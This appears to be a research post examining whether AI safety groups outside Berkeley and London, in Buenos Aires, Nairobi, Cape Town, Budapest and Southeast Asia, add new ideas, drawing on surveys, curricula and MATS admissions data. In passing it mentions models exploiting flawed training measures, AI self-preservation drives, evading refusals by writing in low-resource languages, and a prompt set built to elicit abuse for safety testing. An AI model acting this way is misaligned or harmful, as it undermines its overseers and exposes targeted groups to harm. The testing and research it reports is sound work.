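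Technical researchers disagree about methods as well. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers, and 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area of research. They scored each area they knew from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how much success would reduce severe harm, and for how much progress $10 million would buy. The importance scores for methods of evaluating models had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of only about 0.7 points. The figure was 1.6 for building AI systems with verifiable safety properties and 1.7 for analysing the features and circuits inside neural networks. A spread that wide means that some specialists rated the work near the top of the scale and others near the bottom. Only twelve people rated verifiable safety and only seven rated features and circuits,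 but the result fits BlueDot's reading on interpretability, which includes several attacks on the field.

CaML also put its statements to a panel of 14 researchers. 84% of the forum's voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the researchers were almost evenly split. But the panel was unusual, as one commenter counted about five of the 14 as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital minds.

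An older survey suggests that researchers can overestimate how much their colleagues agree with a well-known view. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers who answered an open call, nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so there is no meaningful response rate. They generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the rest of the community did. They guessed correctly that colleagues preferred evaluations and interpretability to theory. They also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches, though AE Studio works on neglected approaches and so had an interest in that finding. The forecasts are out of date, but the mistake about other people's forecasts could still matter, because a newcomer might adopt a supposed consensus that most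 members don't hold.

### Whether the disagreement reaches basic assumptions

Researchers can disagree about all of this and still share the view of AI that the critics object to. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% both have reason to spend a career preventing it.

Field's survey is a rare comparison of AI safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Only about ten of those worked in AI safety, and most of the ten had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, England. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

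| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

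On the first three statements, the other experts were near the middle of the scale and the safety researchers were close to the bottom. In a group this small, an average of 1.29 means at most one person agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. But the last statement is close to a classic idea in the field, and the safety researchers were only slightly more inclined to agree with it than the other experts. Ten people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent the whole field, and they may have held these opinions before they joined. Still, their answers match the pattern at the summit, where people largely agreed that AGI was coming fairly soon but disagreed about what would follow.

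O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 29 of the 105 research areas in their survey because too few people rated them. These included all 20 areas listed under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They had spread their invitations roughly evenly across categories, so the shortage came mostly from who replied and what they chose to rate. Hardly any respondents gave an opinion on bias, though they could disagree sharply about circuits.

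A wider group of experts spreads its attention more evenly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The response rate was 20% in the two recruitment channels where they could measure it. Each expert picked three main concerns from a list of 24. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by 27% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Concentrated power, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality came next, level with dangerous capabilities. The experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds, which one might expect to bring their views together.

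Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreements that evidence could settle, such as who is exposed to a danger, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to be responsible for it. Common reading can help with the first kind by giving everyone the same facts, but it helps less with the second, because people may understand one another and still want different things.

### Rival groups, and whether they follow geography

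The deepest open disagreement within AI safety is over whether companies should be building advanced AI at all. One forum writer describes two influential groups. The first, which includes MIRI, much of LessWrong, the company Conjecture and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, tends to think catastrophe is very likely and wants development paused or stopped. The second, which includes Anthropic, the research nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, and people around Constellation, an office in Berkeley, develops practical safety techniques and works with AI companies to make the current course of development go as well as it can. Others add academic machine learning researchers and people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions as further groups. These groupings are loose, and the forum writer says most members disagree with one another on many important questions.

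Some researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have dissented more radically. They expected AGI to take longer, were optimistic about alignment and worried about too much regulation, views that together contradict much of what critics say everyone in the field accepts. The same forum writer welcomed this and wanted more groups with their own assumptions. Another reader found it hard to respect an organisation "so obviously wrong" about the most important questions. A third remarked that Epoch's ideas were a new combination of positions on questions that came mostly from MIRI and LessWrong. That description seems fair, because people who have done the common reading can reach opposite answers, even on fundamentals, while mostly addressing the same questions.

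*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* claims that the movements in Britain and the Bay Area already have distinct identities and priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both. It doesn't name the priorities or give any data, and it uses the claim to argue for offices in more cities. The rival groups span both places. Conjecture and ControlAI are in London but are closer in outlook to MIRI, in Berkeley, than to many of their neighbours. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a member of its safety team considers the team a separate group but closest to the people around Constellation. The critic of the February summit named both Constellation and an office in Oxford to describe the outlook the attendees shared. This evidence is impression too, but it suggests that someone's group is a better guide to their opinions than whether they work in Britain or the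 Bay Area.

Regional differences may be clearer among AI researchers outside the safety field. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Several Europeans, mainly from Germany and Britain, were similarly doubtful, and a doctoral student contrasted this with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The study treats these comparisons as speculative because it had so little data. Even if British AI researchers are more sceptical on average, those who choose to work on AI safety may be the less sceptical ones.

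None of these surveys compares the opinions of AI safety researchers in different countries. O'Brien and colleagues asked about expertise, job, experience and employer, but not country. Field compared occupations, and the summit's organisers compared people with shorter and longer timelines. There are larger surveys of AI researchers in general. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000, but most of them have presumably never taken an AI safety course. Saeri and colleagues' panel came from 37 countries, with 79% of its members in Europe or North America. Their paper reports the main results for the panel as a whole, but the data are public. If the data record where each expert lives, someone could already compare regions, although the comparison would mix people who took the field's usual courses with people who have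 never heard of them.

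## The case that groups outside the hubs add views of their own

Nobody has surveyed AI safety researchers in Buenos Aires and Berkeley to compare their opinions, but one can compare what groups in such places teach and publish. People who hold the third position expect a difference. They argue that a group outside the hubs works among different institutions, languages and dangers, so its members will notice problems that people in the hubs miss, even if everyone took the same course. For example, someone who leads AI safety work in Nigeria says that AI could cause a catastrophe without any superintelligent machine, by slowly weakening human oversight in countries where regulators are already weak, and that almost nobody in the field studies this possibility.

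Work done far from the hubs can still follow the hubs' ideas closely. Suppose Dewi takes a well-known test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, translates it into Indonesian and finds that the model refuses less often. The result could be very useful, but it is a local application of somebody else's question and method. Now suppose she notices that many people around her get a model's advice second-hand, from a relative who leaves out the warnings. If she concludes that testers should study what people are eventually told as well as what the model writes, she has added a new idea, because she has changed the question.

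The third position holds only if groups outside the hubs contribute at least some new ideas, because researchers could apply the same tests in fifty languages and still share every assumption behind those tests.

### Latin America

Public debate about AI in Latin America is mostly about bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign technology. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work in 2026 found that there was still little discussion of existential risk, and that people disagreed about whether it belonged in the debate. In Brookings' 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that "AI safety" has no clear definition in the region and perhaps no perfect translation into Spanish.

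A group that took its agenda from its surroundings would therefore probably work on bias or sovereignty. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), probably the largest AI safety group in Latin America, mostly works on other things. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it, and 16 volunteers run it. Its funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, dates its founding to 2024 and lists $60,500 from four funders: $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, $15,000 from BlueDot, $12,500 from Coefficient Giving and $6,000 from Kairos. BlueDot and Kairos also run steps on the usual entry route, and Coefficient helps pay for other steps.

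The teaching comes from the same places. Participants in BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, who need good English, work through BlueDot's alignment course on their own and meet to discuss it. Nine of the 13 sessions cover concepts, and the other four are for a small project with a mentor. Sprejer also facilitates BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, according to BAISH's *Our Team*.

The community started AISAR, an in-person fellowship for people who want to do research, which took six scholars in late 2025 and then planned to take 15. Its seminars, which it advertises in Spanish on a University of Buenos Aires mailing list, cover much the same topics as seminars in the hubs. One was on Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. For another, on how systems learn goals from rewards, AISAR referred readers to a series of LessWrong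 posts.

The seven publications BAISH lists, all from 2025, are also on established topics. Three concern debate between AI systems or the use of several AI judges to approximate human preferences. Another measures how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. The rest are a tool for simulating governance crises, a toolkit for more reliable tests of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and a critique of a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. In that last project, De Leo and five co-authors sought to improve a proposal from the field by finding four ways around the moratorium and suggesting ten amendments to block them.

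None of the seven titles or summaries concerns Argentina or Latin America, and only one of the works, a master's thesis, is in Spanish. The findings may still be new and correct, and Argentines who take up these topics add people the field would otherwise lack. But judging by the questions and methods, a team in London could have written any of the seven. BAISH plans a governance group to advise Argentine politicians, which might lead it to study more local questions.

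Organisers in Brazil had earlier tried to adapt the message. Condor Camp looked for Brazilian university students who might work on existential risk. Someone who worked on it wrote in 2023 that many organisers had felt uneasy talking about future generations in countries with more obviously urgent problems. This person thought it was better to explain how a rare disaster would harm things people already cared about, as the Covid pandemic had harmed schools, hospitals and economic growth. Organisers who followed this advice gave local reasons for a conclusion that came from elsewhere.

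The same writer also argued that governments in poorer countries may see slowing AI down as a luxury of rich countries and respond that they need to catch up first, a point that is easy to miss from California. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have described environmental protection this way, saying that rich countries can afford it because they have already developed. This affects which safety proposals could work in Brazil, though it doesn't contradict the field's view of the danger.

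The advice to new organisers was more cautious. They should start with small educational projects, build a track record and get positive feedback from experienced people before approaching senior decision-makers, because officials who met an unprepared group might dismiss the whole subject. But most of the experienced people were presumably in the hubs, so an organiser in Recife who followed the advice would need their approval before trying anything ambitious.

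Condor Camp and a fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, have since closed. The researcher who mapped the region estimates that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has spent roughly $800,000 on building AI safety capacity there. According to the researcher, when projects rely on it and a few similar funders, local institutions may suspect that they are serving somebody else's agenda, and one funder's collapse can end many projects at once, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022.

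The region's clearest departure from the usual tests is *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil of whether models protect all groups of people equally. Most safety tests sort harmful requests by type, such as fraud, violence or hate speech. A model can score well on hate speech overall and still readily produce abuse about one group that it refuses to produce about another.

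To measure this, Brito and colleagues built a set of 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese, designed to get models to write abuse about 16 minority groups. Each group had about 2,000 prompts in each language where it was included. They used the same kinds of prompt for every group, so that differences would come from how the model treated the group. When they ran the prompts on 14 models, the refusal rate within a single model varied by up to 42% depending on the group. Larger models refused more often on average, but they also had a wider gap between the best and worst protected groups.

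The team then trained one small model on examples from the data, and it became better at refusing abuse about groups that had not appeared in its training. The unequal protection therefore seems to come from how developers train models, not from a limit on what small models can learn.

This work seems to be partly a local application and partly a new idea. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses is a standard method, and an earlier benchmark, CLEAR-Bias, had compared seven groups with 4,400 prompts. But the researchers shifted the focus from what a model refuses to whom it protects. They found the gap in English too, so the result applies well beyond Brazil. Their interest in bias fits both the regional debate and a long tradition of research on bias in language models, so their discipline may have influenced them as much as their country did. Nothing suggests that they entered the subject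 through BlueDot or a hub fellowship.

Other people in the region are building their own AI. LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by a Chilean centre, is trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. It is a response to worries about sovereignty, and the researcher who mapped the region found no systematic safety tests of it. The researcher does see a link between sovereignty and AI safety, because gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that BlueDot covers in its course, resembles the economic dependence and foreign control of infrastructure that Latin Americans have long discussed. People who already think in those terms might have something to add to the theory, though the link is the researcher's argument and not the result of a study.

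### ILINA in Kenya

The ILINA Program in Nairobi teaches hub material but has begun to publish ideas of its own. It runs a seminar and a research fellowship for students and recent graduates from across Africa. ILINA Program (2024) said both had run for two years, and offered seminar places in Nairobi or online. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu to organise a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters greatly) for students in English-speaking Africa. ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a later request to donors for larger stipends, lists helping Africans to join leading fellowships and governance organisations elsewhere among the program's achievements.

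The seminar's reading list would look familiar to a BlueDot participant. Abungu tells participants in *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* that the course doesn't focus on any particular country but will refer most often to the United States and the European Union. The required readings for the week on catastrophic risk are a paper on alignment by Richard Ngo and colleagues, a British government discussion paper, and a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. Ngo also wrote the curriculum that BlueDot's course developed from. Abungu is the lead author of a paper on why countries in the Global South should care about advanced AI, but it is only suggested reading for that week.

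Abungu has participants consider whether people overstate the danger, and the suggested reading includes a conversation between Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, two well-known sceptics. Another question throughout the course is what fairness requires in AI safety. A newcomer can therefore disagree with the readings, but mostly starts from texts written in Britain and America.

ILINA's research topics have become more regional. The list of questions in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* began with a link to a collection of ideas by Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Another question was how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. Anyone who researched that question would have to accept the hubs' main conclusion and look for ways to spread it.

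The next list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, has seven areas, and three are about Africa or the Global South. One is AI policy for African governments. Another is how countries that borrow from European AI law should adapt it to fit their different capacity and goals. The third is how the most capable models could cause harm in the Global South that would not otherwise happen. The remaining areas, such as protection for whistleblowers and the law on AI agents, could also appear on a list from a hub such as London.

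### What counts as a severe harm

The best example of a new idea from any of these groups is in a paper by ILINA researchers and others, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026). The nine researchers object to how AI companies define a severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The researchers keep roughly the same threshold for deaths but replace the fixed sum with 5% of the affected country's gross domestic product (GDP).

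The table shows the difference this makes, using the paper's GDP figures and its example of a $200 billion disaster.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | Size of a $200 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | About 6% of GDP |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | About 150% of GDP |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | More than 240 times GDP |

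The proposed threshold for Britain is close to the one the companies use, but for Kenya it is about one-thirtieth of $200 billion. Ireri and colleagues argue that Britain could cover most of a loss of that size from its $175 billion of reserves, borrow the rest and recover, while Kenya would exhaust its $10 billion of foreign reserves, risk the collapse of its currency and probably need international help for decades. A company that looks only for damage in the hundreds of billions would therefore miss disasters that could ruin most African countries.

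Under this rule, a $500 billion disaster in the United States would no longer count as severe, because American GDP is roughly $30 trillion and 5% of that is about $1.5 trillion. A company could avoid this problem by using whichever threshold is lower. Some researchers already measure harm as a proportion, defining a global catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. But when the proportion is of a single country's economy, the same model, behaving in the same way, could be judged acceptable in Britain and too dangerous in Kenya.

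Ireri and colleagues also think that testers should examine where people will use a model. They describe risk as a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets it do harm) and exposure (how far people come into contact with it). Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has about 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Africa. If a model gives bad advice in a clinic with few staff and unreliable power, nobody may be free to notice, and the error can spread to other services that depend on the clinic.

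They compare this with the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used largely the same approach everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health services could not treat existing cases while money went into eradication. The planners had paid too much attention to the disease, which was the same across regions, and too little to the conditions around it.

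Much of the paper still follows the hubs' way of thinking. It covers sudden, large-scale harm that would not have happened without a highly capable AI model, and leaves out damage that builds up slowly, such as a thousand deaths over ten years. This definition would mostly exclude the gradual loss of oversight that worries the organiser in Nigeria. The researchers adapted standard methods, including expert forecasts and scenario planning, to places with poor internet access or armed conflict. They ran no tests, so someone would still have to carry out such evaluations to find out whether they catch dangers that existing ones miss.

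### Two programmes in Cape Town

A programme's location is a poor guide to what its participants will study. Cape Town, for example, has two AI safety programmes with quite different agendas.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, organised by AI Safety South Africa, ran there for three months and ended in April 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil and the United States. Their mentors worked at Google DeepMind, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Toronto and similar institutions. The organisers took their method from PIBBSS, an established fellowship now called Principles of Intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the fellowship and oversaw the research. Other funders included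 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long supported work on existential risk.

In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), an appeal for extra money, the organisers said topics would follow the foundation's research objectives, although donors could pay for fellows to work on something else. The projects matched that plan. Two fellows built a tool to explore whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a discussion. Another designed a test of whether agents know when to share private information, and a fourth studied how similar agents might come to cooperate. None of these problems is especially South African. The fellowship brought an international programme to a new city, which probably helped people who could not easily have gone to Berkeley.

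The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, works on different problems. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists two government bodies as funders, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The Hub's stated mission includes making sure that African perspectives influence international debates about AI policy, so that Africans do more than respond to frameworks from elsewhere.

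UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* includes plans for ethnographic studies of gender-based violence involving AI, in which researchers would learn about the problem by spending time with the people affected. The initiative also wants to work with affected communities on ways of detecting harm, and to develop small tools for spotting disinformation in African languages. The disinformation tools are mostly a local application, but the ethnography differs from most hub research in both question and method. BlueDot's technical course has no lesson on gender-based violence, and its participants study models far more than they study the people who use them.

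These are plans, so the hub's researchers may still reach familiar conclusions. But the two programmes differ sharply despite being in the same city, and their funders explain the difference better than their location does. A foundation with its own research agenda funded work on that agenda, while two development agencies funded work on violence and disinformation. The programmes do share some people, as Ireri and four other researchers on the paper about severe harm also belong to the African Hub. Two programmes are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a funder who wants new questions from Africa must do more than move a fellowship there.

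### Local courses in Hungary

In Hungary, people have defended local groups mainly for reaching more newcomers. AI Safety Hungary's *AIS Hungary Is Hiring a Part-Time Technical Lead* (2024) describes the group's work as career advice, courses and connections between local and international members of the field. The group does not list research of its own, and it is unclear who paid for its courses.

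*Growing Together* reports that the Hungarian group ran four rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an earlier name for the course that began in Cambridge, between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024. A Dublin programme, *Introductory Courses in AI Safety*, ran one of its courses in parallel with the Hungarian group, using a shared curriculum.

An organiser from Hungary gives several reasons to run a local course even though newcomers could go to BlueDot. In March 2025, BlueDot was accepting only 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and people who missed a deadline could wait months for the next one. Some of those people took the Hungarian group's online course and were grateful for it. A local organiser can also explain which employers are nearby, and newcomers may trust a subject more readily if they hear about it from a friend. Organisers also gain experience,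 which some have used to start larger projects. Even so, this organiser thinks most people should usually go to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them well.

Only one of the reasons concerns new ideas. More organisers would try more ways of teaching and recruiting, and the field could learn which ones work. Better recruitment might bring in people with different views, but it would not by itself change what they read.

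The first teachers in such a group may also have little basis for disagreeing with the material. *The Hasty Start of Budapest AI Safety* describes an early retreat where many attendees had just finished the introductory course. The three more experienced people who helped them had been learning the subject for six to twelve months and had not yet done research. They could answer beginners' questions, but people at that stage probably know the field mostly through its standard reading, so they are likely to pass it on largely unchanged.

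A local group can grow into a source of teaching material for other groups. ML4Good and the French Center for AI Safety both came out of a student group in Paris, and some groups use the Center's textbook in place of BlueDot's reading list.

### Southeast Asia

The case for Southeast Asia is so far about what local experts could contribute. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, made it at the Brookings webinar. Hundreds of thousands of people work in large scam centres run by criminal networks in Myanmar and Cambodia. AI could help these networks write convincing messages, imitate voices and automate fraud, so tests of whether a model helps criminals should draw on people who know how the networks operate.

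Kraprayoon also wants safeguards that work in the region's languages, since people can sometimes get round a model's refusals by writing in a language with little training data. Dewi could check a model's refusals in Indonesian or Javanese from Surabaya, which would apply an existing idea locally. Knowledge of the scam centres might lead to a newer idea. A tester who pictures one skilled hacker will ask whether a model makes that hacker more capable. Someone who has studied the centres may ask how much more money a manager with a thousand unskilled workers could steal with the model's help, and a model that passes the first test could still fail this one.

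Asian groups may well have done research of this kind. Kraprayoon's remarks are no substitute for it, because they describe what such research could achieve and don't include any results.

The other speakers at the webinar differed more from the hubs. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student at the University of New South Wales, called AI safety "a form of technological theology" that ignores present damage, such as the water and electricity that data centres use. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a definition of safety that includes control over local data, economic resilience and the environment. Grace Chege, a researcher at ILINA, defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from the most advanced systems, including present risks that could grow. Chege stressed obstacles in Africa such as poverty, conflict and weak institutions, but stayed much closer to the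 field's usual subject than the other two did.

With only five speakers, this could be chance. But it fits what happened in Brazil and Cape Town, where the work that differed most from the hubs' came from universities rather than from groups that feed people into the field's fellowships. If that holds more widely, people around the world think about AI and harm in many different ways, but much of that variety is among people who don't take AI safety courses and may not want to. The field would gain from their ideas only if its members read their work, collaborated with them or hired them.

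### Whether AI safety is a local problem

Some researchers doubt that any of this matters for technical work. One argues that AI safety, apart from governance, isn't a local problem, so there is no particular reason to build local groups. In this researcher's view, people should look for important work that nobody in the field is doing, wherever they live.

Ireri and colleagues agree with much of this. They reviewed the ways a model can come to pursue something its developers did not intend and found none specific to Africa. Developers everywhere train models by adjusting them to score well on some measure, and a model will exploit a flaw in that measure wherever it is trained. African developers also use the same basic designs as everyone else. Their data may differ, but this leads to a familiar kind of mistake, in which a model generalises badly to conditions unlike those of its training.

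They answer that a general weakness may show up only in particular conditions. Suppose a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests that contain certain English phrases, but not to recognise the danger itself. It would seem safe when tested in English. A request that mixes Swahili and English might reveal the fault, and fixing it properly would make the model safer for English speakers too. The study from Goiás supports this answer. It was designed to compare groups of people, and it found that models' safeguards were less general than their overall scores suggested.

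A company in San Francisco could improve its coverage of Portuguese without researchers outside the hubs, but people in San Francisco would still decide what to test. The company could pay for translations, though these can miss the point of a test. Brito and colleagues used separate collections of English and Portuguese hate speech because an insult that is obvious to Americans may mean nothing in Brazil. The company could solve that problem by hiring Brazilian experts to write the prompts.

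It is harder for the company to pay someone to ask the question, because it has to know that something is missing. The 5% threshold needed no African data beyond a few public figures for GDP and reserves. Anyone in Berkeley could have done the arithmetic, but a fixed sum in dollars looks reasonable to someone whose country could survive losing it. This is the kind of example that the third position predicts, but it is only one, and researchers in the hubs might have thought of it eventually.

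People who ask new questions still need the means to answer them. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware to run a large open model costs from $40,000 to more than $300,000, and they suggest that African researchers apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind for computing grants. At the Brookings webinar, Chege pointed out that the companies alone usually decide which parts of their models to release and sometimes who may use them. A researcher in Nairobi can criticise a company's definition of severe harm in a paper without anyone's permission, but may need the company's help to test its models against a better definition.

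## Who is selected from outside the hubs

Before someone from outside the hubs can do research in Berkeley or London, they have to hear of AI safety, apply, win a place and get permission to travel. People drop out at each step. If those who get through already hold the views common in the hubs, selection alone could make researchers from many countries think alike. The best evidence comes from MATS, which has analysed its own admissions in detail. Most evidence on the earlier steps comes from personal accounts.

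### Hearing of the field

People who never come across AI safety don't appear in anyone's records, so nobody can say how many there are or what they would have thought of it. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, by a former editor in Russian-language media who now lives in the United States, describes finding the field from outside. The editor found information easy to get but contacts hard to make. Anyone can read the forums or watch a conference talk online, but a livestream leaves out the corridor conversations where people suggest projects to one another or explain which organisations are credible.

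This could affect what kind of person joins. A software engineer in San Francisco may take a job in AI safety because a housemate works there, and learn the arguments later. Dewi has no housemate in the field, so if she stays interested, it is probably because the written case for worrying about advanced AI persuaded her. She may therefore agree with people in the hubs before she has met any of them. This is only an inference, and testing it would mean asking newcomers in different countries how they came to the field and what they already believed.

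Introductory courses once rejected few applicants. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers, or about three in four, and estimates that only 18 of the people accepted were already working on AI safety. Who got in therefore depended mostly on who applied. BlueDot has since become far more selective, so its staff now have much more influence over who gets in.

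### English, money and time

Dewi needs English for the course, the forums and the applications, but the former editor thinks the style of argument is harder. People in AI safety like writers to state how uncertain they are, set out their assumptions and separate strong claims from weak ones. These are useful habits, but someone from a tradition where writers show authority by synthesising material without visible hedging may be mistaken for a poor reasoner. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, programmes will favour people who have already spent a lot of time on the forums, where newcomers can learn the style along with the opinions.

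Some people in effective altruism suspect that language matters less than recruiting from famous universities, many of which are in English-speaking countries. In much of the world, strong students are spread across more universities, so recruiters who look for well-known names will miss most of them.

Software that helps applicants with their English may also hurt their chances. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS ran applicants' written answers through a program that estimates whether AI wrote them. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* examines the answers explaining applicants' views on AI risks. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose answer the program flagged, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answer it classified as human-written. The program can be wrong, especially about non-native speakers who used ChatGPT or Grammarly to polish their own writing.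 MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers marked the flagged answers down or the answers were weaker, and it didn't compare native speakers with others.

MATS now forbids applicants from using language models for any part of an application unless a form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who do. An applicant who used Claude to help translate their answers, as the former editor did with the essay about these barriers, would risk disqualification.

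Money is a problem mainly before the fellowship. MATS provides a stipend, housing and travel, which would solve most of Dewi's difficulties, but to get there she would first have to spend her evenings on unpaid SPAR research. The former editor argues that a route like this selects people with savings, a partner's income or few obligations. Mid-career people often have children or a mortgage and can't treat the change as an extended student project.

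Being able to reapply also helps. About a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved in the meantime, or only the stronger ones may have come back. But luck must play some part when competition is this intense. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what organisations have published about hiring, says that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and probably lose good candidates for fairly random reasons. If each application had an independent 5% chance, someone who applied four times would have about a 19% chance of getting in at least once, compared with 5% for someone who had to return to full-time work after one rejection.

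People who can afford to wait may also think differently about AI from people who can't. For example, someone who depends on a government benefit could worry more about the software used to decide who receives it. None of the programmes has published a comparison of the two groups' views.

### Whom MATS chooses

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out about a tenth of them. A second review, which also used language models to score applicants, left 804 for the mentors to consider. The mentors in each research group, or stream, then ranked the applicants they wanted, 189 people in all. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

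Applicants also ranked a list of AI risks by priority. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100, with higher scores for closer matches to a reference ranking. The analysis doesn't say what the reference ranking was.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants by this score into five groups of similar size. The last column below is each group's size multiplied by its success rate.

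| Group | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by mentors | Number ranked (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

Applicants in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be on a mentor's list as those in the lowest. To see how much this changed the group, take the average score in each row and weight it by the number of people:

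- All applicants: (449 × 40.5 + 438 × 57.9 + 440 × 69.7 + 449 × 81.2 + 423 × 94.8) ÷ 2,199 ≈ 69
- Ranked applicants: (17 × 40.5 + 23 × 57.9 + 37 × 69.7 + 47 × 81.2 + 64 × 94.8) ÷ 188 ≈ 77

The second sum assumes that the ranked people in each row had the same average score as everyone else in that row. If so, the people mentors wanted were about eight points closer to the reference ordering than the people who applied, as selection on entry would produce.

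The effect was far from total, since about 40 of the 188 came from the two lowest groups. MATS measures the strength of the link with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1. The risk ordering had an AUC of 0.646. The main score for skills and experience had a much higher AUC, 0.82 across the whole pool, according to the overview by MATS (2026).

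MATS says that most of the effect came before mentors saw the applications, because people with low scores rarely reached that stage. But its figures suggest that the difference kept growing afterwards. Mentors showed some interest in about 71 people from the lowest-scoring fifth and 130 from the highest, for instance by setting them a test. They then ranked roughly a quarter of the first group and half of the second.

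Stronger applicants may simply know the field better, so mentors are not necessarily rewarding agreement. Someone who has read many papers on AI safety can probably guess which risks researchers put first, and has probably done better projects. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* gives some support to this explanation. Among applicants in the main technical track who reached the mentors, adding the risk score to the skills score raised the AUC only from 0.678 to 0.705. The uncertainty range for that increase includes zero, so the risk score may have added nothing.

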